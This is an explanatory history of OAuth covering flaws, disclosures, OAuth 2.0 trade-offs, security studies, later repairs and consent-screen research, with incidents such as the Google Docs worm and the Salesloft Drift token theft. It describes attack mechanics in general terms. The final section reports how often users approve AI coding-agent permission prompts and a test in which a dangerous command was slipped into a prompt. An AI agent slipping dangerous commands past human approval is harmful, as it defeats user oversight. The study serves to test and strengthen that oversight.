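Jane had no way to detect the attack, because she was on the right site and the application asking for access was genuine. The attacker never held the access token, but he could do anything with Jane's photos that the printing site offered its customers. The usual protections against cross-site request forgery didn't help. Even an application that checked everything it could was exposed, because the attacker could act after Jane approved access but before her browser returned to the application.

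Twitter had just begun letting people use OAuth to log in to other sites, and this feature led an engineer at another company to the first signs of the flaw. Marshall Kirkpatrick's article for the technology site ReadWriteWeb, preserved in webdailyfind's *How the OAuth Security Battle Was Won, Open Web Style* (2009), gives this account. Hammer-Lahav, who worked for Yahoo, learned of the problem on Friday 17 April, shortly before he arrived at a small industry gathering in California. While discussing it there, he realised that the fault lay in the protocol and affected all 30 or so companies that offered OAuth.

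Nobody could send out a single fix for everyone, because OAuth was a written specification that each company had implemented itself. Hammer-Lahav phoned Alex Payne, who ran Twitter's API, and by his account Twitter switched off the login feature within 30 seconds. Hammer-Lahav and Messina then emailed the other providers and asked them to keep quiet for a week. About half of the providers had someone at the same gathering. Fifty people from the 30 companies joined a private mailing list, and engineers from Yahoo and Google checked the fixes that small start-ups were planning.

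Many providers shut down their OAuth services while they worked on a fix. Yahoo told developers, in a notice preserved on WebmasterWorld (2009), that users temporarily couldn't authorize new applications but that existing ones would keep working. Existing applications could continue because the attack depended on a new approval.

Twitter disabled OAuth without telling the developers who were building on it why. On 22 April, in *Twitter's official comment on our disabling of OAuth*, Payne (2009) apologised for having said so little. The providers had agreed to keep even the existence of a flaw secret until all of them were ready. He also reminded developers that Twitter's OAuth was still in beta and that nobody had advised them to rely on it alone. The news site CNET reported the same day that there was a security hole but left out the details. In *OAuth vulnerabilities, and insane partial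 disclosure people*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2009) mocked this partial disclosure and invited his readers to guess the details. The full advisory came out at midnight Pacific time, at the start of 23 April.

Parts of the secret were already public. On 16 April, the developer of an application called Twitter Karma had asked on Twitter's public mailing list what stopped an attacker from guessing tokens, and a day later he mentioned session fixation on OAuth's list. He complained in *Guess it’s time to wait for OAuth 1.1* that nobody had credited him. Hammer-Lahav replied that others had reported the threat independently, and that most parts of it had been in writing since the previous November. So the silence mainly stopped people from putting the parts together in public for a few days. It probably did little harm, and Hammer-Lahav's reply suggests that the group hadn't found any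 real attacks. But he told Kirkpatrick that the same approach wouldn't work a year later, when too many businesses would depend on the providers.

Twitter brought OAuth back with two temporary fixes, which Sanford, one of its API developers, described to the mailing list. Request tokens expired sooner, which gave an attacker less time to find a victim. Twitter also ignored any return address that arrived with a request and sent users to the one the developer had registered.

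Version 1.0a, released in June 2009, fixed the flaw properly. The application now had to give the return address in its first, signed message, where an attacker couldn't alter it. After the user approved, the service generated an unguessable verification code and sent it to the application through the user's browser. The application needed that code to exchange the request token for an access token. In the attack above, the code goes to Jane's browser, so the attacker can't use his token.

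Applications had to change as well as services, and they took longer. The Linux distribution Fedora did not issue a corrected version of its OAuth library for the Perl programming language until mid-October, according to LWN's *perl-net-oauth* (2009).

### Twitter turns off passwords

Most Twitter applications still used Basic authentication, a method built into the web's HTTP protocol in which the program sends a username and password with every request. It was so easy to use that a programmer could post a tweet by typing one line at a command prompt, according to Twitter's *tracing traffic through our stack*.

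Payne had been reluctant to give this up. Around New Year 2009, Messina's *Twitter and the Password Anti-Pattern* quoted his objections at length. OAuth users had to leave the application for a browser, log in to Twitter, approve the application's access and then go back. Payne expected many novices to get lost on the way or fall for a fake login page. He also called OAuth "a hassle for developers". Messina conceded that these were good points. But Twitter had just published a warning headed "Don't Share Your Secret Info!", and Messina noted that users had to share their passwords to use the applications Twitter promoted.

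Some evidence supported Payne's worry about users. Pownce, one of the five companies that had pledged support in 2007, put OAuth in its iPhone application. Willison thought Pownce had done this very well, but he found that three of the application's four reviews in Apple's App Store complained about the browser step.

In December 2009, Twitter announced that it would withdraw Basic authentication. The following February, *What's up with OAuth?* (Krikorian, 2010), a message from Twitter's platform team to developers, gave June as the target and listed incentives to switch. Applications that used OAuth could make 350 calls an hour, and Twitter promised up to 1,500. Only these applications could have their own name shown as the source of a tweet.

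Krikorian also offered a concession called xAuth, which let an application exchange a username and password for an access token without opening a browser. He had meant it for developers who needed to convert a database of passwords they already held, and for devices such as games consoles. But Twitter was willing to give it to almost any application that wasn't a website, including phone applications. Users still typed their Twitter password into these applications, which were supposed to keep only the token, but nothing in the method prevented a dishonest application from keeping the password too.

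Developers called the approaching date the "OAuthcalypse". Klabnik (2010), who supported the move, thought that transitions like this need openness, good tools and a real end. Twitter had planned the change for 30 June but postponed it once, to August, because the football World Cup was bringing so much traffic (Dr. Drang, 2010, *Reports of Dr. Twoot’s death…*).

*Twitter API & the Basic Auth Shutdown* (Singletary, 2010), published on 13 August, set out the final timetable for ending Basic authentication. An ordinary application using it could make 150 calls an hour to read data. This limit would fall to 135 on 17 August and by another 15 every weekday after that. Applications with special higher limits would lose about a tenth of their allowance each day. Posting tweets would stay unlimited until the last day.

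Twitter also tested the change by switching Basic authentication off completely for ten minutes at a time. It ran the first test on 13 August with almost no warning, and Singletary announced two more, for 8 a.m. Pacific time on 16 August and 5 p.m. on 19 August.

By 30 August, Twitter allowed only 15 calls an hour with a password, compared with 350 through OAuth, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Twitter change could cause trouble for third-party apps*. At 16:26 UTC the next day, Krikorian set the limit to zero, and Twitter began returning an error for every call that used a password. Singletary (2010) admitted in *On the demise of basic authentication* that OAuth was "obviously more complicated to implement".

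Some programs broke, including Gwibber, a Twitter client for Ubuntu Linux. It stopped updating, and 35 people marked themselves as affected on the bug report, VanDine's *Twitter dropping support for basic auth*. The larger clients had already switched to OAuth.

Hobbyists had the most trouble. One, who used short scripts to post to 11 Twitter accounts, told Singletary he had received notice two days after the change. He understood the need for OAuth but didn't see how a script with no user present could get anyone's approval. Another developer sent him a few lines of code, and by the next morning he had what he needed. Another hobbyist only wanted his events calendar to send a few tweets, but Twitter kept refusing them because he had created his keys while the application was read-only, and changing the setting didn't change the keys.

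Twitter also made an exception for its own software, although it had promised not to favour it. In September the blog Made of Bugs (2010) revealed that old versions of Twitter's Android application could still use passwords, and that anyone could do the same by adding `?source=twitterandroid` to the address of a request.

Twitter told users that their applications would keep working after they changed their passwords. But The Register (2009) had reported the previous November that a thief who got hold of a token would also keep access even after the user changed passwords, and that the user had to know to revoke the token separately. Terence Eden, who raised the problem, said that Twitter didn't make this "wonderfully clear".

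Twitter could impose all this because developers who wanted its data had nowhere else to get it. Email providers, whose users relied on many older programs, took years longer to refuse passwords. At Twitter, Krikorian was already looking forward to a successor that sent a plain token over an encrypted connection instead of using signatures, which he thought would be much easier for developers. Benlog's *an unwarranted bashing of Twitter’s oAuth* (2010), written two days after the shut-off, defended the signed version, which dozens of well-known services were using. It argued that the new version weakened security to make developers' work easier.

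## What did OAuth 2.0 give up to win adoption?

The successor Krikorian was waiting for grew out of Facebook's refusal to adopt OAuth 1.0. In early November 2009 two Facebook employees explained why to engineers from Google, Yahoo and other companies at the Internet Identity Workshop, a gathering of people who build login systems. Shepard and Recordon put speed first in their notes on the session, *Why Facebook doesn't implement OAuth today*. With Facebook's own method, a script in the browser could start fetching a user's data after two HTTP requests. OAuth needed four, two from the site's server and two from the browser. It also produced very long web addresses, which slowed pages down. Most people in the room agreed that the available OAuth libraries were poor.

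Several people asked why Facebook didn't offer OAuth as an alternative. They were told that running two systems is expensive, so Facebook wanted to wait for an open protocol that it could eventually use exclusively. Google and Yahoo had offered OAuth alongside their older in-house schemes, AuthSub and BBAuth, but their engineers reported that most developers still used the older schemes. Shepard and Recordon warned that people who persuade their company to launch a standard nobody uses lose credibility for the next attempt.

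They also complained that standards were sometimes too quick to close security holes that companies tolerated in their own protocols. Facebook, for example, sent the user's session straight back through the browser and kept it in a cookie, so a badly written site could leak it to images or frames on the page. OAuth prevented this but BBAuth didn't, and they asked why the standard couldn't accept a risk that was acceptable in a proprietary protocol.

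### WRAP and the Facebook launch

Engineers from Microsoft, Google and Yahoo were already working on a simpler design called OAuth WRAP (Web Resource Authorization Profiles). Recordon (2009) announced Facebook's support on 17 November in *Evolving OAuth via the Open Web Foundation*. The four companies also put WRAP and OAuth 1.0a under a legal agreement meant to let anyone implement them freely.

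Facebook tested WRAP on FriendFeed, a small social site it had bought. Bret Taylor, who ran Facebook's developer platform, wrote the code and described the experience in *OAuth WRAP support in FriendFeed for feedback*. WRAP had no signatures. Every call between servers went over SSL, the encryption behind https addresses (its modern version is TLS), and the caller included the access token. Taylor found this much easier to program and concluded that he was "simply moving signature calculation one level lower in the stack".

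That is only partly right, because TLS stops outsiders from reading or altering a message in transit but doesn't show that the machine presenting a token is the one it was issued to. FriendFeed's tokens also never expired, and Taylor's sample call put the token in the web address, which servers routinely write to their logs.

In *Implementing the New OAuth WRAP* (Recordon), Facebook promised to build WRAP into its login product the following year. On 21 April 2010, at its f8 conference, Facebook introduced the Graph API, a new interface for developers, and said it had adopted OAuth 2.0 for the API. The IETF working group published its first draft of OAuth 2.0 eight days later. That draft, *The OAuth 2.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, Recordon and Hardt, 2010), combined WRAP with OAuth 1.0a, and its security section contained only the word "Todo".

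Facebook kept its old interface running but reserved future improvements for the new one, a gentler push than Twitter's shut-off date. By September, Microsoft had added OAuth 2.0 to its Azure cloud service, according to CIO's *OAuth 2.0 security used by Facebook, others called weak*. The final specification, RFC 6749, was not finished until October 2012. By then more than a billion accounts could be used with OAuth 2.0, so the working group could change little without breaking running systems.

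### The authorization-code flow

OAuth 2.0 offers several ways to get a token, called grants or flows. The authorization-code flow is for applications with their own server. Suppose Ruth's travel assistant has registered with her calendar provider, which gave it a client ID, `trip-assistant`, and a secret. The assistant has also registered the address where the provider should send users back.

When Ruth clicks "connect my calendar", the assistant sends her browser to the authorization server with this request (the line breaks are for readability):

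```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=trip-assistant
    &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
    &scope=calendar.read
    &state=x7Kq2
Host: login.calendar.example
```

Ruth signs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with a short-lived authorization code:

```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://assistant.example/callback?code=SplxlOBe&state=x7Kq2
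```

The assistant checks that `state` matches the random value it gave this browser. Without the check, an attacker could make Ruth's browser deliver a code from his own account, and Ruth might then save her travel plans in his calendar. If the value matches, the assistant's server contacts the authorization server directly:

```
POST /token
Host: login.calendar.example

grant_type=authorization_code&code=SplxlOBe
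    &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
    &client_id=trip-assistant&client_secret=7Fjfp0ZB
```

The authorization server confirms that it issued the code to this client, that nobody has used it yet and that the return address is the same as before. Then it replies:

```
{ "access_token": "mF9aB5f4", "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600, "refresh_token": "tGzv3JOk" }
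```

From then on the assistant needs only one extra line in each request to the resource server:

```
GET /events?day=thursday
Host: api.calendar.example
Authorization: Bearer mF9aB5f4
```

The access token lasts an hour. After that the assistant exchanges the refresh token for a new one without involving Ruth.

The authorization code flow sends only a code through the browser, because web addresses end up in histories and logs. A thief who finds the code can't exchange it for a token without the client secret. The token travels directly from the authorization server to the client's server.

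Anyone can read the source of a script that runs entirely in the browser, so a secret stored in it isn't safe. For these applications, OAuth 2.0 had the implicit flow, which skipped the authorization code and put the access token itself in the return address. This took fewer requests, as Facebook had asked.

### What the signature had done

OAuth 1.0's signatures limited the damage when a request went to the wrong server. If a mistake in the assistant's settings sent Ruth's calendar request to a thief's server, under OAuth 1.0 the thief would get a signature for one request to his own address. The real calendar would reject that signature because the host name is part of the signed text. Under OAuth 2.0, he would get the token itself and could use it.

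Hammer-Lahav, who was editing the new specification, warned publicly in September 2010 that TLS guarantees nobody else is listening, but the server at the other end may still be hostile, and if a client sends a bearer token there "it's game over". He conceded to critics that the danger was modest while each application dealt with a few services its programmers had chosen, but said it would grow once applications began discovering services on their own, as many AI agents now do to find their tools. Ben Adida, a security researcher, had said WRAP's approach might be worse than passwords, because users couldn't tell whether an application's server was checking certificates properly.

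Supporters of the new design thought the signatures were too much work for developers. Dick Hardt, one of the editors, said that developers had to "go and write all this signing code". Eric Sachs of Google's security team told CIO that people who design web applications aren't security experts and struggle to understand security models. Supporters also had a point about protection, because TLS hides the whole exchange, which signatures don't do.

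The April 2010 draft by Hammer-Lahav and colleagues offered a compromise, in which a client could ask for a token with a matching secret and sign its requests. The client signed a much simpler text than in OAuth 1.0, made up of the time, a random string, the name of the algorithm, the type of request, the host and the address, joined by commas. It didn't have to sort parameters or encode anything twice. But bearer tokens were the default, and the working group later moved signing to a separate draft, which it never finished.

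### Hammer resigns and Bray replies

Hammer-Lahav, by then known as Eran Hammer, left the project in the summer of 2012, after three years and more than two dozen drafts. The security blog Financial Cryptography reproduced the opening of his 26 July statement, in which he called OAuth 2.0 "a bad protocol" and his biggest professional disappointment.

Hammer blamed most of the faults he saw in OAuth 2.0 on a conflict between the web and large corporations. He thought web developers wanted something small that worked the same way everywhere, while companies selling identity systems to corporations wanted options for their customers' existing software. The group settled disagreements by making things optional or extensible. OAuth 1.0 had been a protocol, and OAuth 2.0 became a "framework" from which implementers assembled their own protocols. In *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, Sporny (2012)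 also quotes Hammer's objection to short-lived tokens. Developers no longer had to sign requests, but they had to track when tokens expired and replace them, which Hammer considered more work than they had saved. He predicted major security failures within a couple of years.

The specification supports his complaint about interoperability. Dark Reading quotes the specification's warning that, on its own, it is "likely to produce a wide range of noninteroperable implementations". It leaves client registration partly undefined, along with how a program finds a provider's servers. The former manager of the OAuth server at Yandex, the Russian search company, wrote in *OAuth is not a protocol* (2012) that he had always found it odd how many details were left to each implementer. Linkey's *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, by a developer who was building a library from the thirtieth draft, describes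 the document as a mess and refresh tokens as needlessly complicated.

Tim Bray, a developer at Google who had co-edited the XML standard, replied two days after Hammer's post. Bray had no part in designing OAuth 2.0 but had used it heavily for months. Google offered many programming interfaces, some of which handled real money, and a growing share of them accepted only OAuth 2.0. It worked, didn't involve passwords, and was much better than what Google had offered before. Bray doubted that code written for Google would work unchanged with Facebook, but wasn't sure that mattered. He argued that interoperability is a matter of degree and should be judged by whether its benefits justify the effort. He agreed with Hammer about the corporate requirements, many of which he found incomprehensible, but thought the core was still intact.

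James Roper, commenting under Bray's post, pointed out the weakness in using Google as evidence. Developers wanted access to Google, so they would have written the missing software for any protocol it invented. A start-up can't count on that. It needs to be able to point its customers to a standard library that works.

Others thought Hammer had misjudged his role. Hannes Tschofenig wrote on the IETF's mailing list that an editor had stepped down because the group rejected his view on certain design decisions, one of them about security, and that this was not uncommon. In Forrester's *Identity Protocol Gut Check*, an analyst noted that an IETF editor is supposed to record the group's consensus, and that Hammer had no product depending on the outcome. She also saw the framework as an advantage because people could build things on it that its designers hadn't planned, as a group she chaired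 was doing.

### What the security studies found

Sun and Beznosov (2012) published the first large test of OAuth 2.0, *The Devil is in the (Implementation) Details*, in the same month as RFC 6749. They built sample applications for Facebook, Google and Microsoft to see how each had implemented OAuth 2.0. They then chose 96 English-language sites with Facebook login from Google's list of the thousand most visited. They recorded the browser traffic, worked out attacks by hand on 15 of the sites, and tested all 96 with semi-automatic tools.

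On 32% of the sites, an eavesdropper on the network could pick up access tokens. On 64%, an attacker with a stolen or guessed login credential could sign in as the victim. Nine per cent accepted the user's Facebook profile as the credential, so the attacker only needed the victim's public account number. Another weakness, on 34%, was that the site could log a visitor into the attacker's account because it hadn't tied the response to the browser that made the request, which is what `state` is for.

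Sun and Beznosov's highest figure was that tokens could be stolen from 91% of the sites, but only if the attacker could first get his own script onto one of the site's pages. This flaw, called cross-site scripting, was common, but they simulated the script and didn't look for real holes. The theft worked because, if the user had already approved a site, Facebook issued a new token without asking again. Even sites that used the safer code flow were exposed, since the attacker's script could start an implicit flow in the site's name.

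Sun and Beznosov traced these weaknesses to the removal of signatures, the implicit flow and the automatic repeat approval, and credited the same features with OAuth's rapid spread. The convenience was hard to remove. In December 2011, during the study, Facebook stopped its toolkit from storing access tokens in cookies, where eavesdroppers could read them, but many sites then put the tokens in cookies themselves.

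OAuth 2.0 wasn't designed for logging in. A token shows that someone has permission to fetch data, but it doesn't show that the person at the keyboard owns the account. Many of the faults came from sites using tokens as proof of identity, a problem OpenID Connect later addressed.

*OAuch* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2022) summarises several later studies that found similar problems. Chen and colleagues examined 600 popular mobile applications, judged almost 60% of the implementations faulty, and found no improvement two years later. Shernan and colleagues found that only 4 of 13 providers enforced protection against cross-site request forgery, and that a quarter of the OAuth sites among the web's top 10,000 appeared vulnerable. They traced some of these problems to weak sample code. Li and colleagues found at least one serious vulnerability in 69 of 137 leading sites that used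 Google's sign-in.

Philippaerts and colleagues tested 100 providers instead of the sites. Their tool simulates an application and runs 113 checks, drawn from the OAuth standards, on how a provider responds. The average provider had left out about a third of the recommended protections, including a fifth of the compulsory ones. Ninety-seven had no defence at all against at least one known threat. To check the tool, they carried out four kinds of attack on the providers, and its predictions were wrong less than 2% of the time. The study didn't count break-ins, so it doesn't show how often the missing protections led to one.

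Ambiguity in the specification contributed to the problem, along with careless programming. *OAuth 2.0 Redirect URI Validation Falls Short, Literally* (Innocenti, Golinelli and colleagues, 2023) examined the rule that a provider must compare the return address in a request with the registered one. RFC 6749 calls for a simple comparison of the two strings, but the text it relies on doesn't clearly rule out an address that begins correctly and then continues, so a provider could accept such an address while following the specification. Of 16 major providers, 6 accepted altered paths and 10 accepted altered parameters. An attacker would need another flaw in the application to steal an account this way.

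Hammer was therefore right to predict failures, but the missing signatures explain only some of them. Signing requests wouldn't have stopped a site from treating a public account number as proof of identity, or a provider from accepting the wrong return address. Making protections optional caused more of the failures, which is closer to his complaint about compromise. Bray was right that the protocol worked and removed passwords. None of these studies compared OAuth with the password sharing it replaced.

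### The repairs

The IETF has since brought back much of what OAuth 2.0 gave up, a piece at a time.

| Repair | Problem | Published | Time since RFC 6749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKCE (RFC 7636) | Stolen authorization codes | September 2015 | 3 years |
| Certificate-bound tokens (RFC 8705) | Stolen access tokens | February 2020 | 7 years |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Stolen access tokens, without certificates | September 2023 | 11 years |
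| Security best practice (RFC 9700) | Unsafe options in the original | January 2025 | 12 years |
| OAuth 2.1 | Rules scattered over many documents | Still a draft in September 2026 | 14 years so far |

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) was designed for phone applications, which can't keep a client secret because anyone can take the program apart. On some phones, a hostile application could also claim the same return address as a genuine one and receive its authorization code. Willison explains in *OAuth from First Principles* that without a further check, anyone holding the code can exchange it for an access token, so the server has to make sure that only the program that started the request can do so.

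With PKCE, the application makes up a new secret for each request. The specification's own example goes like this:

1. The application generates a random string, the verifier: `dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk`.
2. It runs the verifier through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into 32 bytes and that nobody knows how to reverse. Here the bytes begin 19, 211, 30.
3. It writes the bytes as text in base64url, an encoding that uses one character for every six bits. In binary, the first three bytes are `00010011 11010011 00011110`. Regrouped in sixes they are `000100 111101 001100 011110`, or 4, 61, 12 and 30, which stand for `E`, `9`, `M` and `e`. The whole result, the challenge, is `E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM`.
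4. It sends the challenge with the authorization request, and the server stores it with the code.
5. To exchange the code, it sends the verifier. The server repeats steps 2 and 3 and issues a token only if the result matches the stored challenge.

An attacker who intercepts the code, and even the challenge, can't work out the verifier from them. The method takes a developer only a few lines of code. It also turned out to help applications that do have a secret, because it stops an attacker from inserting a stolen code into his own session with the genuine application.

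PKCE protects the authorization code but not the access token that follows. To protect the token, it has to be sender-constrained, so that it works only for the client that received it. With certificate-bound tokens, the client proves its identity with a digital certificate when it opens the TLS connection, and the token works only over connections that use the same certificate. This suits banks' servers better than phones or browsers, where certificates are awkward to manage. An earlier attempt, Token Binding, depended on browser support, and Google removed it from Chrome in 2018.

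DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties a token to a client at the application level. The client creates a public and private key pair, and the authorization server links the token to the public key. With each call, the client sends a short statement signed with the private key, containing the request type, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. A thief with only the token can't sign a new statement. This is recognisably OAuth 1.0's signature again, but the signed address leaves out the query parameters, which makes signing easier and protects a little less. DPoP remains optional, and most tokens are still bearer tokens.

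RFC 9700 restricts the options that had proved unsafe. Applications should no longer use the implicit flow, and nobody may use the password grant, in which users typed their passwords into the application, much as in Twitter's xAuth. Providers must compare return addresses exactly, with one exception for programs running on the user's own computer. Applications without a secret must use PKCE.

Innocenti and colleagues date the first draft of this document to 2017, nearly eight years before publication. Philippaerts and colleagues explain that the OpenID Foundation's certification tests left out the document's advice because implementers technically didn't have to follow a draft. Services could therefore pass without the best-known protections.

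Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2020) posted the first working-group draft of OAuth 2.1 on 30 July 2020. It is meant to replace RFC 6749 with one document that includes the repairs and leaves out the implicit and password flows. Draft 16 by Hardt and colleagues (2026) is dated 3 September 2026, and the group aims to send the text to the IETF's steering group for approval in December. The Model Context Protocol already builds on the draft, and some implementers are deploying it, as Facebook did with OAuth 2.0 in 2010 before that standard was final.

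### A cleaner design that few people use

The IETF also tried starting again, forming a separate working group in 2020 to write the Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP). It published GNAP as RFC 9635 in October 2024. GNAP was not designed to be compatible with OAuth 2.0.

With GNAP, Ruth's assistant would first contact the authorization server directly, instead of sending her browser there with the request in the URL. It would send a structured message listing the access it wants, the ways it can put Ruth in touch with the server, and its public key. The server would reply with a page for her to visit, and might ask for more information before deciding. Since Ruth's browser never carries the details of the request, nobody can alter them there. The assistant signs its messages with its key, so it may not need to register beforehand. Tokens are tied to that key unless the assistant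 asks for a bearer token, whereas OAuth 2.0 uses bearer tokens by default.

GNAP fixes much of what Hammer complained about, but it has had little use. Its best-known adopter is Open Payments, a payments interface backed by the Interledger Foundation. Most providers that might switch already run OAuth and would have to support both systems for years, a burden Shepard and Recordon had cited in 2009. GNAP was also no easier for developers than OAuth 2.0, whereas OAuth 2.0 had spared them the signatures OAuth 1.0 required.

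OAuth had meanwhile gained GNAP's main advantages through extensions. Since 2021 a client has been able to send its request directly to the server before involving the browser, and since 2023 it has also been able to describe the access it wants in a structured form and sign its calls with DPoP. In mid-2026 the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page listed nine more active drafts. As Hammer feared, a developer has to read far more documents than in 2012 to use OAuth well, but extensions also let providers adopt GNAP's improvements one at a time, without replacing anything that worked.

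## Do consent screens limit what applications take?

The repairs to OAuth protect codes and tokens from theft, but they don't affect what the user agrees to on the consent screen. Ruth can keep her travel assistant out of her email by refusing that scope, but only if she reads the screen, understands it and is willing to refuse.

The best evidence on whether people do this comes from Android phones, where apps also ask for specific kinds of access, such as the calendar or microphone, and wait for the user to agree.

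### What Android users noticed and understood

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied this page in *Android Permissions*, using an online survey of 308 Android users and interviews with 25 people, who installed apps on their own phones while the researchers watched. The researchers didn't reveal that they worked on security until the end of the interviews.

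In the survey, 17.5% of people said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the interviews, 4 of the 24 people (17%) whose attention the researchers could judge looked at the permissions. Another 10 knew about the permissions list but ignored it, and the other 10 didn't know it existed. The interview sample is small, but the two different methods gave nearly the same figure.

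Only 8 of 302 survey respondents (about 3%) correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half the answers included at least one correct option. Many people seem to have relied on the large category headings. Android listed the permission to dial phone numbers under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought this permission let an app charge their credit card as knew that it let the app make calls.

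The interviewees also had to say whether an app they used could send text messages, and they did no better than chance. To be sure that an app can't do something, a user has to know that it requires a separate permission, and Android had more than 100 permissions.

More than half of the survey respondents claimed to have abandoned an installation because of permissions. But only 5 of the 25 interviewees could describe doing so, and two of those five had understood hardly any of the permissions on their own phones. Almost all the interviewees read reviews, so Felt and colleagues hoped that the attentive minority, about a fifth of the interviewees, could protect everyone else by writing them. OAuth consent screens, however, usually don't come with reviews.

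Three interviewees said they used to read the permission lists but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning, so a warning was little help in judging whether an app was dangerous. Felt and colleagues recommended dropping warnings about harmless permissions and describing risks instead of technical resources.

Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved the requests to run time. An app now asks for microphone access when it first needs it, and the user can refuse and keep the app. Android's designers had avoided this because they feared that frequent prompts would teach people to press "OK" every time.

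In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and asked them about their permission decisions just after they made them. Participants accepted 84% of requests. Refusal rates ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone, and people often decided based on whether the app should need the data. This clearly improves on a page that most people ignored. But at the end of the study, the researchers asked participants how they would feel about apps on their phones having certain access, without telling them that the apps already had it. In 29% of cases, participants were not at all comfortable.

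Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, repeated much of this with 1,719 people in 10 countries. Users were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected. They refused 15.4% of requests that came without an explanation from the app and 7.1% of those that had one. Explanations may help people decide well, but false ones also help apps get permission. The study cites an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant share of the stated purposes were wrong.

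Run-time prompts didn't end the confusion either. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* drew on the settings of 4,636 Android users, 20 interviews and surveys of 1,559 people, and found several common misunderstandings of the new system. Many OAuth consent screens are closer to Android's old permission list because they present several scopes together before the user has tried the application.

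### The Google Docs worm

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving emails, apparently from people they knew, inviting them to open a Google Doc. The link led to Google's real authorization server (Zdrnja, 2017, *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs*). There, an application that an attacker had made and named "Google Docs" requested permission to "read, send, delete, and manage your email" and "manage your contacts" (Tom's Hardware, *Google Responds To Mass Phishing Attack*). If a user agreed, the application sent the same invitation to their contacts.

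The standard advice against fake login pages is to check the address, but that would not have helped here because the address was correct. Only the application's name was false, and Google displayed the name the developer had chosen. A user could have worked out that the real Google Docs has no reason to ask for access to her email, but only if she knew how Google's products work together.

Google ended the campaign within an hour by removing the fake pages and applications, and it revoked all of the attacker's access (Google, 2017). It said the campaign affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users. Gmail had more than a billion users, so this could still mean several hundred thousand people. Nobody had to change their password, because the attacker held only tokens.

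Google (2017) told developers on 11 May that some new web applications would need a manual review taking three to seven business days. Until an application passed, anyone outside its development team would see an error message instead of a consent screen. In July Google announced further protections against unverified applications. In effect, the company had decided that it couldn't leave users to judge unreviewed applications themselves.

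### Friends' data on Facebook

In 2018 the public learned how much data an application could take from people who had never seen its consent screen. Facebook's Graph API, which used OAuth 2.0, originally let an application request data about a user's friends as well as the user. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, offered a personality quiz that requested both, and about 270,000 people installed it. Facebook later estimated that Kogan had passed data about up to 87 million people, more than 300 per installation, to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. For most of them, the data included their public profile, the pages they had liked, their birthday and their city.

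The quiz had permission to collect data about users' friends, but that permission came from the people who took the quiz, not from the friends themselves. Friends could prevent the collection only by changing a separate privacy setting, which they had no reason to look for. The scopes also didn't control what happened to the data after it was collected. Facebook's rules forbade Kogan to pass it on, but Facebook had no technical means of stopping him once it was on his servers.

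Facebook had already announced in April 2014 that applications would no longer get data about friends who hadn't approved the application themselves, and that its staff would review requests for anything beyond basic information. But existing applications had a year to comply, and Kogan collected much of his data during that year. Facebook learned from a Guardian report in December 2015 that he had passed it on. It removed the quiz and asked for written assurances that everyone involved had deleted the data.

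When newspapers reported in March 2018 that copies of the data might survive, Facebook promised to audit applications that had obtained large amounts of data before the 2014 change, and to cut off an application's access if the user hadn't opened it for three months. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion penalty against the company for breaking an earlier privacy order. A better consent screen would have helped little, because the quiz-takers would still have been deciding for their friends. The 2014 change addressed this by requiring each person's own approval.

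### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, which stores their customer records, so Drift's servers held OAuth tokens for all of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025. From there they reached Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens.

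*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the theft, reports that from 8 to 18 August the thieves exported large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys, which they could use to break into other systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

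Each company had chosen to connect Drift, and the stolen tokens gave the thieves access only to data Drift was allowed to see. But a scope that lets a chatbot look up one customer also lets a thief copy the whole customer table. Tying the tokens to cryptographic keys would have stopped the thieves only if Drift had kept the keys somewhere they couldn't reach.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its application store. Google found that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of accounts. It revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. The thieves could reach only the email accounts that users had connected to Drift, not others at the same company, so in that respect OAuth limited the damage. SecurityWeek reported that the connection between Salesforce and Salesloft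 was working again by 7 September.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

A phone app requests microphone access once, but an AI agent may request permission for something every minute. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked before changing any file or running any shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

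Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

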